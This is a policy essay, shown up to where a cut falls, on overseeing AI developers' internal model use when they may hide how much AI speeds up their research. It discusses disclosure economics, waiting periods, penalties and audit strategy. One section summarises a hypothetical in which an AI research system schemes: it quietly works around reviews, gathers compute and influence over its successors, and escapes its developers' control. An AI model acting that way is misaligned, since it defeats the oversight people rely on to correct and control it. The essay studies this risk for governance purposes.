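# Oversight of internal AI use when developers gain from hiding how much it speeds up their research

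## What internal deployment is and why outsiders cannot see it

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model inside the company that developed it. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose models and also use them heavily. Their staff work with a new model for weeks or months before any customer does, using it to write code, run experiments, generate training data and help build its successor.

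If internal deployment of AI models speeds up a developer's research, its next models arrive sooner, and everyone else has less time to test or prepare for them. Only the developer's employees know how large the speedup is. Boards, evaluators and governments have begun to ask about it, but the developer may have reasons not to tell them.

### Internal deployment, automation and acceleration

Researchers define internal deployment differently. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, defines it as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization", which excludes any model that the developer also sells. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) drops this restriction because a model on public sale may also do the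 developer's most sensitive work, such as engineering, evaluation and safety research. The broader definition is the right one for questions about research speed, because a model speeds up its developer's work just as much when customers can buy it too.

Staff may use a version of a model that the public never gets. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe "helpful-only" variants, which comply with any request, and internal systems that can read the company's private code, write to experimental code and launch training runs. It can also be hard to say when internal deployment began, because a model may gradually change from an experiment into something people rely on.

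AI research automation means that AI systems do parts of the work of building and improving AI. Early forms include neural architecture search, in which an algorithm tries out model designs. Current forms go much further. Benzinga (2026), citing Anthropic's own risk report, reported that by August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that the company merged into its production codebases.

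Acceleration is the number of times faster a developer's AI progress runs because of this automation. At 2x, a year of progress takes six months. Acceleration is easy to confuse with similar-sounding figures, as a hypothetical case from Stix and colleagues shows. They start from an estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, so that after one year a developer can reach the same performance with a third of the computing power. Suppose AI systems triple that yearly factor, from three to nine. Efficiency then grows by a factor of $9^t$ in $t$ years, so the threefold gain that used to take a year takes half a year, because $9^{1/2} = 3$. Tripling the yearly factor is therefore an acceleration of 2x, not 3x, because the gains compound.

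Counts of output can mislead by much more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times the earlier level, but says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. In August, the company still put its acceleration below 2x.

### Degrees of concealment

An overseer is anyone with a duty or right to check the developer. Concealment is any way of keeping an overseer from learning how much AI speeds up the developer's research. Lying is the most extreme form, and probably the one developers need least.

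The mildest form of hiding the speedup from AI is not to measure it. A developer that has never estimated the speedup can truthfully tell a regulator that it has no figure. Charnock and colleagues note that disclosure rules might encourage this, since a developer under pressure to publish could avoid looking too closely at its own practices in case it has to report what it finds.

Measuring AI use poorly has nearly the same effect as hiding it. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report drew on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, for reasons including its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a survey is poor by accident or on purpose.

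A developer can also measure and then report late or not at all. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety framework, sets out which model capabilities trigger which precautions. Version 3.0 suggested that some internal deployments oblige the company to publish a discussion of the model's risks within 30 days. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, argues that the company probably failed to publish one on time for Claude Mythos Preview. The post's stronger argument concerns an early release to a small set of outside customers, which might have triggered the duty at once. The dispute is about what a clause in a voluntary policy means, so it is weak evidence of concealment, but it shows how much discretion a developer has when it both sets the deadline and interprets it.

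A developer can also record information but redact it from the version others may read. Publishing a conclusion but withholding the evidence has a similar effect. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research evaluations and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic had shared some of this evidence with METR in other collaborations, but the public had to take the conclusion on trust. Developers have honest reasons to withhold information, since details of how they use their models can help rivals and thieves.

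Understating means choosing a low figure to report, such as the lowest of several defensible estimates. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate its risks if no outside party can check the report. Lying goes further, because the developer reports a figure it knows is false.

They nonetheless think that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators can later hold published frameworks and reports against a company. This is a fair point about lies and understated figures, but a much weaker one about milder forms of misleading. For example, a developer that never measured how much AI sped up its research has no internal figure that could contradict its public statements.

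### Six weeks with Claude Mythos Preview

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic gave its own staff access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. It announced the model on 7 April. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the interval at "at least six weeks". According to the blog post *Claude Mythos* (2026), an accidental data leak had exposed the model's existence some days before the announcement.

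Outsiders know what happened at the start of the interval only because the company later described it. In its *System Card* (2026) for the model, Anthropic wrote that it had been worried enough about the model's strength to hold a 24-hour internal review of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. This was the first time Anthropic had held such a review before widespread internal use. The review was meant to give assurance that the model would not damage the company's own infrastructure. Even after 7 April the public could not use the model. Anthropic gave access to a small number of partners for cyber defence, because the model could find and exploit previously undiscovered software flaws.

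Six weeks is not long by earlier standards. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch, and Stix and colleagues point to its Voice Engine, which the company finalised in late 2022 and did not make public until early 2024. Delaney and colleagues think the internal period has shortened since GPT-4, though they note that its exact length is often unknown. Calendar time may also be a poor measure of how far behind outsiders are. At an acceleration of 2x, six weeks holds twelve weeks of progress at the old pace, so a developer could halve the wait and still leave outsiders as far behind as they were before the acceleration.

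Developers may hold models back for longer, or never release them, for commercial reasons. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, ask why a company would sell its competitors a tool that could speed up their research. AI researchers seem to find this reasoning plausible. Of the 20 interviewees in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) who clearly addressed the release of models capable of AI research, half expected developers to keep them internal and only a fifth expected public release. One described a developer keeping its strongest model and selling cheaper ones trained on that model's outputs. Interviewees also said that the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting about capabilities work against secrecy. These are the opinions of only 20 people, too few to predict what developers will do.

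### What a release reveals

Once a developer sells a model, outsiders can learn about it without the developer's cooperation. Kwon and Casper list the sources of information: the product's arrival on the market, user reports, analysis by researchers, media coverage and scrutiny by competitors. A model that stays inside the company produces none of these, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to disclose. Regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or what staff use them for, and the new laws that mention internal use also have gaps.

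Kwon and Casper contrast this with other dangerous industries. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site who can see monitoring data in real time, and drug companies must submit trial protocols to the regulator before testing begins. In both industries, the regulator can see the risky phase as it happens. AI law mostly imposes duties when a model is released, by which time much of the internal use is over.

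"None" is a little strong, given the Mythos leak and the boasting that interviewees described. But such signals are haphazard, and learning from a leak that a model exists is far from measuring what it has done for research.

Even a full release would leave acceleration mostly hidden. Anthropic found that the gains of Claude Mythos Preview over earlier models were above the previous trend. It attributed them to factors other than AI-accelerated research and concluded that the model did not cross the threshold at which a developer must act, which Anthropic defines as compressing two years of progress into one (2x). It also wrote that it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. Outsiders with access to the model can check whether its capabilities jumped but not why, because that depends on how the work was divided between people and machines inside the company,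 which tests of the finished model cannot reveal. Anthropic's explanation may well be right, but only its employees could confirm it from their own knowledge.

### What could go wrong out of sight

Stix and colleagues describe the two scenarios that worry them most. In the first, people lose control of AI systems that automate AI research, partly because the systems improve so quickly. A developer that keeps replacing its automated researcher with a better one leaves little time to check each version, and society gets no warning because the improvements happen inside the company.

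The rest concerns scheming, which Stix and colleagues define as an AI system covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They imagine a system with the broad mission of improving AI research. It cuts training costs, so its developers give it more resources and autonomy. Reviews and legal checks slow it down, and when it quietly works around one, its success reinforces the habit. Over time it gains computing power, access and influence over its successors, and by the time its developers notice, they may be unable to regain control.

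In the other scenario, the AI systems follow orders, and the danger comes from the people who give them. A company, or a few people inside it, uses automated research to pull far ahead. Stix and colleagues argue that this could be almost impossible to detect if the gains come from better software, because outsiders would see no surge in chip purchases or construction. A small group could then have abilities in persuasion, cyber operations and strategy that rival a state's.

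Both scenarios are hypothetical, and each depends on a premise that a sceptic can reject. The scheming scenario requires AI systems that scheme well, but in April 2025 Stix and colleagues could cite only incompetent attempts in controlled settings. The undetected rise to power requires software gains to continue without much new hardware, since otherwise construction and chip orders would expose the developer. The argument from speed requires only that research runs faster than outsiders believe.

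Hidden acceleration at a single developer could concentrate power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, and that advanced AI could remove this need. One of their main concerns is a small group with exclusive access to the strongest systems. Acceleration widens a developer's lead, and concealment keeps others from reacting to it. If a developer progresses twice as fast as an initially equal rival, after one year it will be ahead by a full year of progress at the rival's pace. If the rival and the government believe the developer is only 1.2 times as fast, they will expect a lead of about ten weeks.

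### Who could find out

Several parties could, in principle, learn the true figure. Company officers apply the developer's safety framework and decide whether a model has reached a threshold. The board of directors can question management and replace it. Employees see the work directly, and some will take a concern to an authority or the public. Outside evaluators, which are independent of the developer, examine its models or practices. METR has done this in pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. An embedded evaluator works from inside the company, with access close to an employee's. Regulators can demand reports, and California's already receive regular summaries of large developers' own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

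These overseers differ in their legal powers and independence, but whether a developer could hide something from any of them depends on where the overseer gets its information and whether the developer can block or shape that information.

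## What developers gain and lose by hiding acceleration

A developer that could hide its acceleration may not want to. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, volunteered in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mostly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and that this was starting to happen at Anthropic too (Amodei, 2026). This suggests that developers do not always understate their acceleration. Looking fast impresses some of their audiences and alarms others.

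### Reasons to keep quiet

Developers have an obvious reason to hide acceleration from competitors. A rival that learns research automation works can move staff and computing power into it with less fear of waste. Charnock and colleagues note that figures on how a developer divides its computing power could expose its research strategy, or a new training run long before release. They also expect that news of a large shift towards internal use could push rivals to speed up their own AI research automation. So a developer might stay silent to protect its lead or to avoid starting a race, and outsiders couldn't tell which from the silence alone.

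A high figure can also trigger duties. Anthropic used a threshold of 2x when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview. In November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A developer at 1.2x gains little by shaving its estimate, and one at 4x would need a brazen lie to get under the line. Close to 2x, a defensible change of method can decide whether the duties apply. (That an outside evaluator published a figure makes shaving harder for Anthropic than for a developer that marks its own work.)

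Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer may attract scrutiny from regulators and the public by disclosing that its models work with little human supervision. They also concede that summarising the information reduces the embarrassment without removing the risk. They reply that developers benefit from finding worrying uses before these become incidents. This seems right for accidents, which developers also want to avoid, but it is less convincing for acceleration, which they want more of.

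### Reasons to advertise

Investors and customers like speed. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering on record in November 2026, raising $81 billion. A company in that position wants buyers of its shares to believe that its next model will come soon and beat the competition. Anthropic also sells models that write code, so every claim about how much they help its own engineers advertises them. It published one such claim for Mythos Preview, an average fourfold productivity gain among its staff.

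Candour may help developers recruit. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which good practice at one company leads others to adopt it. Many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, Amodei writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that candidates who want to look like a good cultural fit will cite the practice whether or not it mattered to them, leading the other company to overrate its importance.

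However much openness helps a developer recruit, the benefit comes from practices that recruits can see, such as hosting outside evaluators or publishing long risk reports. Few recruits could tell whether a report's estimate of AI acceleration was fair. A developer can therefore earn a reputation for candour and still report the lowest estimate it can defend.

### When each motive wins

Firms that depend on outside capital have the most reason to boast about how much AI speeds up their research. In recent years that has applied more to Anthropic and OpenAI than to Google and Meta, which have large advertising businesses. The incentive should be strongest just before a share sale or a product launch. A developer that trails the field also risks less by boasting, because it has no lead to protect.

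A developer gains most from hiding acceleration when it is clearly ahead, has found a way of working that others could copy, or has an estimate of the speedup that is near a threshold. It also gains more while legislators are deciding how strict to be, and much more once a law makes a delay depend on that estimate.

Both motives can operate in the same company at once. Talk of AI progress speeding up across the industry excites investors and supports a case for regulation without triggering the consequences that a figure for one company's own acceleration can. Anthropic put its figure below 2x in August 2026, and Amodei published the first essay in September. The two statements are consistent, since 1.8x would be a drastic speedup by ordinary standards. But a less scrupulous developer could make the same pair of statements with a falsely low figure and benefit from both. So developers profit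 from understating acceleration mainly when they report specific numbers, at moments when those numbers have consequences.

### Does silence give a developer away?

Perhaps none of this matters, because an overseer can draw conclusions from a developer's silence. Economists have studied this kind of inference since the early 1980s, mostly in cases where sellers know more about their goods than buyers do. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman who has a chart on which one model has the lowest lifetime cost. A wary buyer wonders about the charts the salesman didn't show.

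In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that if sellers can prove the quality of their goods at no cost, buyers can assume the worst of any seller who doesn't, so every seller except the worst will offer proof. Economists call this result unravelling.

To apply it here, reverse the direction, so that "good" means slow. Suppose there are three developers, with accelerations of 1x, 2x and 4x, and each wants the overseer to think it as slow as possible. The overseer knows that these three types exist but not which developer is which. If all three stay silent, the overseer's best guess for each is the average:

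$$\frac{1+2+4}{3} \approx 2.33$$

Suppose three developers have research speedups from AI of 1x, 2x and 4x, and outsiders assume that a silent developer has the average speedup of all the silent ones. The 1x developer doesn't want to be taken for 2.33x, so it proves its true figure. The two still silent now average 3x, so the 2x developer proves its figure too. Outsiders can then infer that the last developer is at 4x, even though no law required any of them to disclose.

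If this worked in practice, oversight of acceleration would be easy. It depends on several conditions, and AI developers fail most of them.

If the overseer can't verify claims, the 4x developer can say "1x" as easily as anyone else. All three developers then say it, so the overseer learns nothing and still estimates 2.33x for each. This hurts the developer that really is slow, which gives slow developers a selfish reason to want credible outside evaluators. Proving slowness is also harder than proof was in the furnace shop, because a developer can demonstrate a fast automated researcher but must open up the whole company to show that it has none.

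Robert Verrecchia (1983) modelled what happens when disclosure has a cost. According to *Discretionary Disclosure*, Zhu's 2015 lecture slides on the model, the manager releases information only if it is better than some threshold. Suppose that proving its figure hurts a developer as much as a rise of 1.2 in the overseer's estimate. The 1x developer still offers proof, because its total burden is then 2.2, compared with 2.33 if it stays silent. The 2x developer would bear 3.2 if it offered proof but only 3 if it stayed silent with the 4x developer, so it stays silent, and the overseer cannot tell the two apart. If the cost is high enough, nobody offers proof.

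Disclosure can be costly even when it requires little paperwork. Ronald Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (1986) defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of the firm's future cash flows. A detailed account of how a developer automates its research fits that definition very well.

**Knowledge.** Dye showed in an earlier paper, from 1985, that unravelling also fails when outsiders don't know whether the manager has any information to disclose. Suppose each of the three developers has only a one-in-two chance of having measured its acceleration. A developer that has measured 1x or 2x proves it. One that has measured 4x says nothing, and hides among those that never looked. The overseer's best guess for a silent developer is then:

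$$\frac{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac73 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13\cdot 4}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13} = 2.75$$

A developer with a 4x speedup can therefore pass for one with 2.75x by staying silent, without lying. If nine in ten developers measured their speedup, the estimate for a silent one would rise to about 3.6x, and silence would hide very little.

The same example shows that disclosure rules can discourage measurement. While publication is voluntary, a developer gains by measuring because it can publish a low result and withhold a high one. If a law makes it publish whatever it finds, that gain disappears, because the average result it can expect to publish, 2.33x, is what the overseer would have assumed if it had not measured. If measuring takes any money or effort, the developer is then better off not measuring. A law that requires publication should therefore also require measurement.

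To interpret a developer's silence about its research speedup, an overseer also has to know whether the developer wants to overstate or understate it. A developer courting investors would like to appear to have a 4x speedup, while one worried about a threshold would like to appear to have none (1x). If the overseer can't tell which concern matters more to the developer, it can't tell whether the developer is hiding a high speedup or a low one.

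### How a compulsory wait raises the reward for hiding

Amodei's first essay proposed three steps: evaluators working inside each developer, limits on the rate of progress agreed among democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The second, from 30 November 2026, turned this into a five-part outline for legislation. Developers would assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test models, and government could block a release or an internal deployment. Evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. The outline also included a capability threshold that would stop models whose safety and security had not kept up, and a waiting period.

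The waiting period is the measure most directly relevant to concealment. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a developer could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend this period. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, which still allows the new model to do safety and security work.

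It is easy to put a number on what a cheat would gain. Let $b$ be the developer's acceleration with its old model, $a$ its acceleration with the new one, and $W$ the length of the wait in days. An obedient developer makes $bW$ days' worth of progress during the wait, counted at the pace of unassisted research. One that secretly uses the new model makes $aW$. The reward for cheating is the difference:

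$$(a-b)\,W$$

If a model raises acceleration from 1.5x to 2x, a developer that hides the jump to avoid a 60-day wait gains the equivalent of 30 days of unassisted progress. If the model raises it from 2x to 4x, the gain is 120 days. For that larger jump, the gain would be 180 days with a 90-day wait and 28 days with Anthropic's 14-day wait. The reward grows with both the length of the wait and the size of the jump. Lawmakers would want long waits for models that make big jumps, and developers have the most to gain by hiding those jumps.

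Forecasters have modelled the wait's longer-term effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a 60–90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the 14-day wait by about two weeks, but stresses that the uncertainty is wide. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They use the same group's model, so the two estimates are not independent. The delay is short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind, so $a-b$ in the formula is usually small.

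Gould and Bostock estimate that a developer that ignored a 60-day wait would end up about four months ahead of an equal rival that kept to it. They treat this as a criticism of the wait, since Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. But Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports Amodei's remark that the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so even a wait that critics find too weak could decide which lab leads.

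The rule delays internal use only of significantly more capable models, so the simplest way to evade it is to deny that a model is significantly more capable. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) addresses this more explicitly than most proposals. The developer files a fingerprint of the model's exact weights with an auditor, and the waiting period starts on that date. But the process can begin with the developer's own claim about whether the rule covers the model, with a penalty, not yet specified, if the claim turns out to be wrong. A developer could also make many small improvements, each too minor to trigger the rule, or label capability research as safety research.

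Without checks on compliance, a waiting period mostly constrains honest developers. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even a rule about internal deployment that doesn't mention computing power needs audited reports of how developers use theirs, since a developer could otherwise do the forbidden work on machines nobody is watching.

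An honest developer has a reason to support such checks, because it loses ground to rivals that cheat. According to Scientific American, Anthropic had said before either essay that a pause would need a credible way for the leading labs to show they had slowed.

### Is it regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. If Anthropic is doing this, it would want to exaggerate how fast AI is improving rather than hide it, because alarm leads to rules that benefit the company.

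In September, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, which set off the new push for AI reform (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Sacks also asked why companies that want to slow down need the government's approval (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). Scientific American quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that Anthropic's earlier call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

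Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the more careful case. Karpf grants that Amodei is probably sincere but objects that the proposals all benefit Anthropic. The company wants government to require everyone to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, at a time when it is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale.

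Amodei addresses Sacks's question in the first essay, where he writes that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. A company that slows down alone also loses its commercial position to those that don't. Anthropic has nonetheless taken some steps alone, including the 14-day wait and a delay of at least six weeks, until January, to the start of its next large training run.

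The outline's content is better evidence than anyone's motives. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, as Parekh notes, so it would not impose costs on small newcomers, which is the usual way incumbents use regulation to their advantage. It would leave states free to pass stricter laws, and compliance would not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points. A company seeking protection would probably ask for limits on state laws and on its own liability.

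On the other hand, weak rules can benefit incumbents just as heavy ones can. A company could sincerely want regulation and still prefer rules it finds tolerable. Häggström, who had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, reckons in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that Amodei's offer amounts to slowing to 85. Lifland welcomes the waiting period but would make it longer.

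If Karpf is right about capture, Anthropic gains when the public believes that AI in general is accelerating. But it would still gain nothing from a high official figure for itself once the law made such a figure trigger a wait. Anthropic would then have an incentive to exaggerate the industry's speed and understate its own.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took a different approach in an essay published on the same day as Amodei's second. It calls for shared limits on AI capability but, as Parekh points out, does not specify a government role, a waiting period or a means of enforcement. A developer that endorses limits without these gets good publicity and has no new reason to hide anything.

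### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so American securities law now gives it a reason not to overstate or understate how much AI speeds up its research. Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, forbids false statements and half-truths about facts that matter to investors. A developer that overstates its acceleration wrongs investors who buy its shares at too high a price, while understating it wrongs those who sell for too little.

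The rule already covered Anthropic's private fundraising. A stock market listing adds regular public reports, a share price that reacts to news, and many shareholders who can sue together. Being listed also makes it riskier for a company to tell different audiences different things. If it tells investors that AI has transformed its research and tells a regulator that its acceleration is well below the threshold, a plaintiff's lawyer can compare the two documents.

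Silence is much safer, even when another rule requires the company to speak. The SEC requires listed companies to discuss known trends likely to affect their results, and in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) shareholders sued a company that had allegedly failed to do so. The Supreme Court held that such an omission violates Rule 10b-5's ban on half-truths only if it makes something the company did say misleading. Shareholders therefore have little basis to sue under that ban if a company says nothing at all about acceleration. The SEC can still enforce its own requirement, and people who bought shares in a public offering can sue under a different law if the offering document omitted required information.

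A developer's estimate of how much AI speeds up its research is partly an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about share offerings, the Supreme Court held that an opinion can mislead if the company doesn't believe it or leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would want to know. A developer that publishes only the lowest of five estimates takes a legal risk that it would avoid by publishing all five.

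Securities law protects investors, though, and investors may not much mind a developer lying about how much AI speeds up its research. Shareholders usually sue after a price falls, and news that a developer is faster than it had admitted might well push the price up, leaving few people with losses to claim. The exception is when the news comes with a penalty or a ban. A compulsory wait would make that more likely, because a figure above the threshold would then delay the next product, which investors care about.

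It is unclear how much investors care about a slowdown. Anthropic's shares had dipped below the offer price of $83 the week before Amodei's second essay, which included a training delay and a 14-day wait. The Straits Times reported that on the day the essay came out, the shares were up about 8% in early trading, at $98.85. One morning's trading proves very little, but investors did not obviously punish the company for slowing down. The same report attributed the gap between the 14 days Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 Amodei recommends to the pressure on AI labs to keep pace, including pressure from investors.

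## How large a penalty must be before honest reporting pays

Investors and recruits have little reason to punish a developer for understating its acceleration, so most of the deterrent has to come from overseers. Economists who study crime have a simple model of how strong it must be. Let *G* be what a developer gains by concealing, *p* the detection probability, and *F* everything the developer loses if an overseer finds out. On average, concealment is worth *G* minus *pF*, so honest reporting pays only if

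$$pF \ge G, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad F \ge \frac{G}{p}$$

The model comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. Becker assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time, and that they keep the gain even if convicted. The second assumption fits AI research better than theft. Police can return stolen goods, but if a developer secretly uses a new model for two months, a court can't take back what its staff learned.

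If concealment is worth $100 million and the overseer has a one-in-five chance of discovering it, the penalty must be at least $500 million. If a court could also take back the whole gain, $400 million would be enough, because the developer would keep the gain only in the four cases out of five where the concealment went undetected.

The table shows how the required penalty rises as detection becomes less likely. The last column shows how long a company with revenue of $10 billion a quarter would take to bring in the amount of the penalty. That was OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

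| Detection probability | Penalty needed to deter a $100 million gain | Time to take in that much |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $200 million | 2 days |
| 20% | $500 million | 5 days |
| 5% | $2 billion | 18 days |
| 1% | $10 billion | 3 months |

California's law on frontier AI sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, which a company with about $40 billion in annual revenue takes in every 13 minutes. That fine deters only concealment worth less than $1 million if detection is certain, and less than $200,000 if the chance of detection is one in five. A court could impose more by finding several violations, but it would have to find 500 to reach $500 million, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

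Better detection is the usual remedy when fines are too small, but it works only if the penalty exceeds the gain from hiding. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a similar model to India's data protection law and concludes that the regulator's capacity to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine. In its illustrative figures, compliance costs a company 100 million rupees a year, while a breach risks a fine of 2.5 billion and a reputational loss of another billion, so a 3% chance of punishment is enough to make compliance worthwhile. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the report that influenced California's law, told CalMatters that the law's effect depends heavily on the agencies that enforce it and their resources. More resources would raise *p*, but if an AI developer gains $100 million by hiding and its only loss is a $1 million fine, no detection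 probability is high enough.

The penalty for lying also has to be larger than the penalty for whatever the lie hides. *Optimal Fines and Auditing When Wealth is Costly to Observe* shows this for offenders who pretend to be poor to get a smaller fine. The best fine for the lie equals the fine for the offence divided by the probability of an audit. If the fine for breaking a waiting period is $50 million and overseers audit one report in four, the fine for lying about it should be $200 million. If the law sets the same maximum fine for both, a developer that has already broken the rule can expect to pay less by lying. This is true even if a developer caught lying pays both fines, as long as the probability of detection is below one half.

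### Which reports to check

An overseer can't examine everything a developer does, so it has to choose which reports to verify. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied this problem for lenders and insurers. One party knows how a project turned out, and the other can find out only by paying for an audit. Townsend showed that the best contract with fixed rules calls for an audit only when the reported outcome is bad. The lender audits a borrower who claims to be unable to pay but not one who repays in full, because borrowers have no reason to overstate a project's returns.

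Low reports of acceleration are the ones to check, because a developer can avoid the waiting period by reporting 1.8x, just under a 2x threshold. A developer that reports 3x and accepts the wait has little reason to have inflated the number, unless it is trying to impress investors.

Townsend also found that checking suspicious reports at random can be better than always checking them. The threat of an audit keeps people honest even when some reports go unchecked, and each skipped audit saves money. Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, showed that when a principal, such as a tax authority, can't see people's wealth, it should be more likely to audit those who report less.

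Suppose a law makes developers wait longer the more AI speeds up their research, and that the wait costs a developer with a 4x speedup $120 million, one with a 2x speedup $40 million and one with a 1.5x speedup nothing. The penalty for a false report is $400 million, and an audit always detects one. A 4x developer saves $80 million by reporting 2x, so the overseer must audit 20% of the 2x reports to remove the incentive. The same developer saves $120 million by reporting 1.5x, so the overseer must audit 30% of the 1.5x reports. The overseer need not audit 4x reports. If an audit detects a false report only half the time, both percentages double.

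If the law has only one threshold, every reported figure below it benefits the developer equally. The overseer should then check all reports below the threshold at the same rate. If it checked those just under the threshold more often, a dishonest developer would report a lower number.

Auditing companies at random works best when there are thousands of them. With a handful of frontier developers, an overseer would do better to visit all of them and choose at random what to look at, such as which week's computing records to open or which research team to interview.

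### Why some developers would still cheat

In game theory, an inspection game is a contest between an inspector and someone who might break the rules. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) illustrates it with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. Suppose a ticket costs €3, the fine for travelling without one is €60, and each check costs the transport company €1.50. If inspectors check one passenger in 20, a fare dodger pays an average of €3 in fines, the same as the ticket price, so dodging the fare saves nothing on average. If one passenger in 40 dodges the fare, each check brings in an average of €1.50 in fines, the same as it costs, so the company gains nothing by checking more or less.

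These two rates are the only ones at which neither side wants to change. If everyone bought a ticket, the company would stop wasting money on checks, and people would start to travel free again. So some passengers will cheat as long as checks cost anything.

The equivalent for a developer is an audit that costs, say, $5 million. If the penalty is $500 million and the overseer values it at the full amount, one report in 100 will be false. If the penalty is $1 million, the audit costs five times what it can recover, and an overseer that has to balance its books won't run it. Regulators care about more than income from fines, but their budgets are limited.

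If the overseer gets no benefit from the fine itself, a larger fine in this game leads the overseer to check less, and the amount of cheating stays the same.

The overseer can do better by committing itself in advance. In an arms-control version of the game, Avenhaus shows that an inspector can induce a state to comply by announcing a checking rule, provided the state believes the inspector will follow it. This is an argument for writing the audit rate for AI developers into law, because an agency that sets the rate each year will be tempted to cut audits after several clean reports.

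Even then, some cheating would remain. An audit rate just high enough to deter a developer with $100 million to gain won't deter one with $300 million to gain, and the overseer doesn't know which it is dealing with. If the gain is larger than the penalty, even auditing every report isn't enough. Regular fare dodgers also came to recognise the Munich inspectors, and developers will similarly learn where auditors usually look.

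Avenhaus also considers false alarms, in which an inspector accuses someone who has obeyed the rules. These are likely with acceleration because honest people can estimate it differently. Suppose an overseer punishes a concealing developer 20% of the time and an honest one 5% of the time. Only the 15-point difference deters concealment, so the penalty needed to offset a $100 million gain from it rises from $500 million to about $667 million. An honest developer would then lose about $33 million on average. Judges would rightly hesitate to impose such a penalty based on a disputed estimate, which weakens the threat further.

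### Stop orders and contracts

An overseer can avoid putting a price on acceleration by taking away time instead of money. Cheating on a waiting period of *W* days gains a developer $(a-b)W$ days' worth of progress, where *a* and *b* are its accelerations with the new and the old model. Suppose that when an overseer discovers this, it orders the developer to stop using its newest model for *S* days. The order costs the developer $(a-b)S$ days of progress, and honesty pays if

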